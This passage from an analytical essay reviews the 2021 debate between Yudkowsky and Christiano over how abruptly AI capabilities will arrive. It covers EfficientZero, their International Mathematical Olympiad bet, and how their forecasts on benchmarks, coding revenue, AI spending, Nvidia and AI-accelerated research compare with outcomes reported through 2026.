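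The reader also suggested that cause and effect may run the other way. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract crowds because ordinary researchers can make progress and get paid for it, while fields that offer a few large improvements stay small. If so, crowded fields would tend to show smooth progress even if the crowds did nothing to make it smooth, and heavy investment in AI would not by itself remove a large discovery that was there to be found. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from Christiano's historical examples. Christiano was also less certain than his tone in the chats suggests. He told the reader that he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagined.

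### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in current research. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* had introduced EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from two hours of play. On a benchmark designed for such limited play, its mean score was 194.3 percent of human performance and its median score was 109.0 percent. EfficientZero extended MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns to predict how a game will unfold without being given the rules.

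Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to present-day AI. He considered this line of work the closest thing to a path to general AI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, so he did not think neglect could explain a jump in it. He understood MuZero to have trained on 200 million frames of play and EfficientZero on 100,000, or 2,000 times fewer. He cautioned that MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level, and that he could not tell how many frames it would have needed to match EfficientZero.

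That unknown number was the one that mattered. (The frame counts were also wrong. The 200 million frames belonged to a more efficient version of MuZero that reuses past play, and without that reuse MuZero needed 20 billion. The benchmark allows 100,000 actions, each lasting four frames, so EfficientZero saw about 400,000 frames.) Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied, reasonably, that a ratio of scores means little and that the better question was how much more play the older method would need to do equally well. The writer Gwern guessed from the learning curves that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about 3.8 times as much. Yudkowsky was not yet confident in that figure, and Christiano suspected that the true one was higher.

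Christiano did not find even a fourfold gain surprising. MuZero had never held the record on this benchmark. In late 2020 the record belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group. Combining SPR's better way of learning to predict what would happen next in a game with MuZero's better search was bound to improve on both. DeepMind turned out to have a very similar result that it had not yet published. By Christiano's rough estimate, the amount of play needed had fallen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the year of EfficientZero. He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had spent 2020 trying hard to learn from little data and had failed.

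Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then asked whether Yudkowsky had meant that a fourfold gain would overturn Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said he had at first assumed the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He wrote on 5 November that fourfold over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Three weeks later he conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favor.

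Later work on Atari gives another reason not to judge a gain by its size alone. Agent57, the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, needed nearly 80 billion frames. *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* describes a successor that needed 200 times fewer. Its designers combined several techniques for using less data. Agent57 had used data inefficiently, so a 200-fold gain is what one would expect from Christiano's claim about easy gains.

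The episode fit Christiano's claim about future spending less well. Yudkowsky argued that if neglect explains a large jump in learning Atari games, it may also explain one when general AI arrives, because people may again have done little on the decisive line of research since a prototype two years earlier. Ngo added that DeepMind seemed to regard Atari games and learning from less data as important steps toward general AI. If DeepMind had left such a step mostly to academics, that counted against the idea that everyone pushes hard on whatever leads to general AI.

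Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value and was a small part of DeepMind's work. He thought the problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be, and he expected such AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's worldview depended on the decisive research being mainstream, Christiano said something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption".

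### If the assumption fails

On 21 September Christiano agreed that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast". He said this could happen if self-improvement were a neglected problem like Go, since work on it might then go from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. A week earlier he had said that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought an abrupt takeoff very likely if people for some reason refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. In each case people suddenly put a lot of effort into a problem where easy gains remain.

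Yudkowsky could imagine the first general AI coming from an approach that dozens of competitors were racing to develop. He thought this slightly less likely than its coming from an approach outside that race, and he expected disaster either way.

The two men therefore agreed that general AI could arrive as abruptly as AlphaGo did if it came from a problem as neglected as Go. They disagreed about whether it would come from such a problem. Total AI spending cannot settle that, because if companies spent a trillion dollars enlarging the same design, a different design would still be about as neglected as Go was in 2014. The outcome would then depend on whether the new design received money while it was still worse than the old one, as Christiano expected. There was little time for that in Go, because AlphaGo went from its first win over a professional to beating Lee Sedol in about five months,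 and DeepMind kept the first win secret for more than three of them.

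## What each man predicted, and how the predictions stand

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo, and Christiano had a similar complaint about him. In their first conversation, on 14 September (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano wrote that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 one could have drawn from Yudkowsky's views looked "much more wrong than right". He told Yudkowsky to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen".

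A week later, Christiano argued that neither man could have a better track record if their methods gave the same answers about everything before the end of the world, and that they could bet wherever the answers differed. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models and coding models, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of various industries or the price of computing, and said Yudkowsky could name any other quantity.

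Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) continued the argument in comments on the published log. Christiano called AlphaGo "very unsurprising" and said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky replied that saying so in retrospect was not enough. He gave some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, who he said had clearly predicted them. By that standard, neither man gets credit for AlphaGo, since Yudkowsky had not predicted it either.

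### Why they could not find bets

Both men forecast the near future by extending trend lines, as superforecasters do. Yudkowsky said he would not necessarily predict a break in a dataset that already had two years of trend behind it. He did expect some trends to break upward, because somebody would find a faster way of doing something than anyone had foreseen. But he could not say which trends, and he admitted that he could not have singled out Go in 2015. He said that to bet against Christiano in 2015, he would have needed a portfolio of trends.

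In a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than expected from the growth in model size. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He worried about how Christiano would define a "break" in a trend, and about companies tuning their systems to well-known benchmarks. He also expected them both to look up how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at the same number. He would then complain that Christiano would have predicted fewer breaks from his worldview alone, and Christiano would complain that Yudkowsky would have predicted more.

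Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was also hard to bet on. He expected the world to look fairly ordinary until AI ended it, and nobody could collect winnings after that. If the two men bet on rapid economic growth, Christiano could win while both were alive, but Yudkowsky hardly could.

Christiano had reason to be frustrated, because Yudkowsky was using past surprises as evidence against a way of thinking while declining most chances to test it. Still, predicting that some trends would break, without saying which, was a real position. The two men could have tested it with a set of benchmarks, but they never drew one up.

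### What they did commit to

On 21 September Yudkowsky suggested a looser alternative to betting, in which they would discuss where AI was going over the next three years and somebody would review the conversation afterwards. If a prediction that both men endorsed came true, it would not count in favor of either. Christiano and colleagues then spent about an hour producing rough predictions, in addition to those from the week before.

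| Subject | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Passing through the human range | The time from first competence to beyond the best humans keeps shrinking, as from chess to Go | Slow passage on many tasks, over years but not decades |
| Benchmarks | Some trends break upward, but he cannot say which | Performance mostly follows the growth in model size |
| Language models | Need a large change of design to get past GPT-3's limits | Bigger models, perhaps with a different training objective, are enough |
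| Coding tools | Five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two would both be unsurprising | Revenue starts below $10 million a year, then doubles every year |
| Spending | More than $50 billion on one project would begin to favor Christiano | About $10 trillion on the whole effort to build transformative AI |
| Nvidia, the chipmaker | No prediction | Its lead and its high prices erode |
| World output | No four-year doubling before the end | Growth of 10 percent in some year before the end is very likely |

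Both men expected the time programs take to go from strong amateur to best human to shrink, so their predictions about speed are closer than they look. Christiano expected this because it had taken decades in chess and Go. Yudkowsky foresaw that both would claim the same data as support. He wrote that somebody would collect the data, and that he would then say the times were shortening as he had predicted, while Christiano would say they were shortening on trend.

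### The Olympiad bet

In the comments under the first log, they found one formal disagreement, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Yudkowsky thought computer theorem-proving might be held back by the lack of an enabling idea, as computer Go had been until researchers combined neural networks with tree search. He wrote that he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and success at the Olympiad in 2024. He was therefore predicting a possible repeat of AlphaGo in a named field.

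Christiano at first put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025 below 4 percent. After checking recent papers and medal thresholds, he found that solving four of the six problems earned a gold more often than he had remembered. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, records his final figure as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on its number and subject.

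The stakes were points of credibility, which one can calculate from the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would have given the actual outcome a slightly higher probability:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx \frac{1}{8} \text{ bit}$$

A bit here means a factor of two in the relative odds of two forecasters. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

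In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score. Its systems solved four problems, including the one the fewest contestants had solved, although some of the solutions took days. Under Christiano's rule, a different problem counted as the hardest that year, and the systems failed to solve it. He had also said in advance that a silver would not change his mind.

Systems from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard a year later. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei on OpenAI's test conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and written proofs in ordinary language. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4 percent chance did not happen.

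The question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the prediction site Manifold includes Christiano's clarification that the AI had to exist before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter under Christiano's post says he confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but at 16 percent he still thought the event probably wouldn't happen. His figure wasn't unusual, either. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have gone higher, which made Christiano uneasy about the bet even then, though the Metaculus forecast was about 8 percent.

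Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that the pace of progress depended more on engineering effort and social accidents than on gradually building larger models. He would update less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. He also said that the bet would provide little evidence about progress in crowded fields, because people had invested little in theorem-proving.

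That makes the Olympiad an awkward test of his explanation for AlphaGo. The explanation allowed for a jump there because the task had been neglected. But Wei said that OpenAI had used a general language model rather than a narrow method made for the contest, and language models were by then among the most heavily funded technologies in the world. The jump on a neglected task had therefore come from a crowded field. Similarly, in Go, DeepMind brought in neural networks that others had developed for different purposes.

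### Speed through the human range

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, September 2026). How much credit OpenAI deserves is disputed, but AI took only about 14 months to go from matching the best school students at the Olympiad to solving a problem that had defeated professional mathematicians. That supports Yudkowsky's prediction of shrinking times. Christiano's example of a stretch he expected to take years was an earlier one, from a median high-school student to an Olympiad medallist. Mathematics was also no longer neglected by 2026.

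Two benchmarks show comparable speed. One, ARC-AGI-3, tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

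Eight months is much shorter than Christiano's "years", so the result favors Yudkowsky, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Christiano had warned in 2021 that scores on hard problems stay flat for a while and then rise, even when the underlying ability improves steadily, so one should measure across a range of difficulties. The task is also hard to classify as neglected or crowded, because the test was new and has no commercial value, but every large AI company was working on general reasoning.

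The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it uses work that people pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for two slightly older models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

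Freelance work was not a neglected target, so Christiano's theory allows fewer surprises here. Progress was faster than he led people to expect, which favors Yudkowsky. But companies released systems that completed a fifth of the projects before one completed two fifths, and two rival companies were tied at about 21 percent, whereas Go had no such competition at the top. These weaker rival systems favor Christiano.

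None of this settles the prediction about benchmark scores breaking above trend. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index are famous partly because scores on them rose so fast. A set of benchmarks chosen in 2021 would also have included some whose scores rose more slowly.

### Coding tools, spending and Nvidia

On 14 September Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable when it appeared. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they made programmers much faster.

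Christiano got the direction right, but his revenue figure was far too low. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that one product, Claude Code, had reached revenue of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. Yudkowsky had half-offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve, and he would have won, but he deserves little credit because he had ruled out almost nothing. Claude Code grew this fast even though the coding market was already crowded. Christiano can fairly answer that several companies had been selling weaker coding tools for years.

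His prediction about spending has held up better. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years through their Stargate project. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

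These sums are mostly for buildings and chips, which also serve paying customers, so they aren't directly comparable to research budgets. Stargate's figure was also planned spending. Even so, spending is well past the scale at which Yudkowsky said an outside observer should begin to lean towards Christiano. He called $50 billion weak evidence. He guessed that spending $10 trillion would be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own, and nobody has come near that amount on a single project. All this money is going into the crowded mainstream of the field, as Christiano expected, so it doesn't settle whether a decisive method could come from outside it, as Yudkowsky worried.

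Christiano was wrong about Nvidia. He estimated that it sold its graphics chips for ten times what they cost to make, and he expected competition from Google and others to reduce that markup. He also expected Nvidia's shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use TSMC as the comparison. He admitted that he had made the same bet the year before and lost.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 65 percent for the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 and 75 percent three years later. Averaged across the company, its prices rose from nearly three times the cost of production to four times. Its market value rose roughly ninefold between September 2021 and October 2025, while TSMC's rose about two-and-a-half-fold.

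Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own, and Christiano had told him that without one he could not claim a win afterwards. Yudkowsky did remark at the time, however, that a markup of that size was a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". AI chips attracted heavy investment in these years, yet one company kept a large lead. That counts somewhat against Christiano's broader expectation that heavy investment lets competitors catch up.

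### What kind of model, and how much effect

Christiano thought GPT-3 often failed to grasp what was going on, and that this would fade as companies built larger models and perhaps changed the training objective. Yudkowsky agreed that it would fade but expected a big architectural innovation first. Wei described OpenAI's Olympiad model as a "reasoning LLM" (large language model). The main publicly known change since GPT-3 has been in training. Companies now use reinforcement learning to reward models for reasoning their way to correct answers. That fits Christiano's guess better, although companies no longer publish their designs in enough detail for anyone to be sure.

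Christiano's clearest success may be the gradual use of AI in AI research. In 2021 he expected AI to double the speed of the field, and to double it again some months later, while humans were still doing part of the work. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026), by an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Speeding up AI research is one of the least neglected problems in the industry, and AI's help with it arrived in stages. Yudkowsky's prediction was about full automation, so the estimate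 does not contradict it.

Christiano has most to explain about the economy. World output still grows at its old rate, far below the 10 percent a year he thought very likely at some point before the end, let alone the pace of a four-year doubling. His test remains open, because world output hasn't doubled in one year either. But in 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. His answers included AI that looked very smart without adding much value, and a giant project to automate a company like Google from within that had no large effect on the outside economy.

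AI companies now earn and spend too much for either description to fit completely. Yet AI can solve a Millennium problem and speed up its own development while world output stays on its old path. Yudkowsky expected that combination in 2021 because he thought regulation and slow adoption would limit AI's effect on output. Christiano instead expected the effects to build up gradually, and they still may. Under his post on the Olympiad bet, he wrote that worldviews seldom "get falsified so much as modestly undermined".
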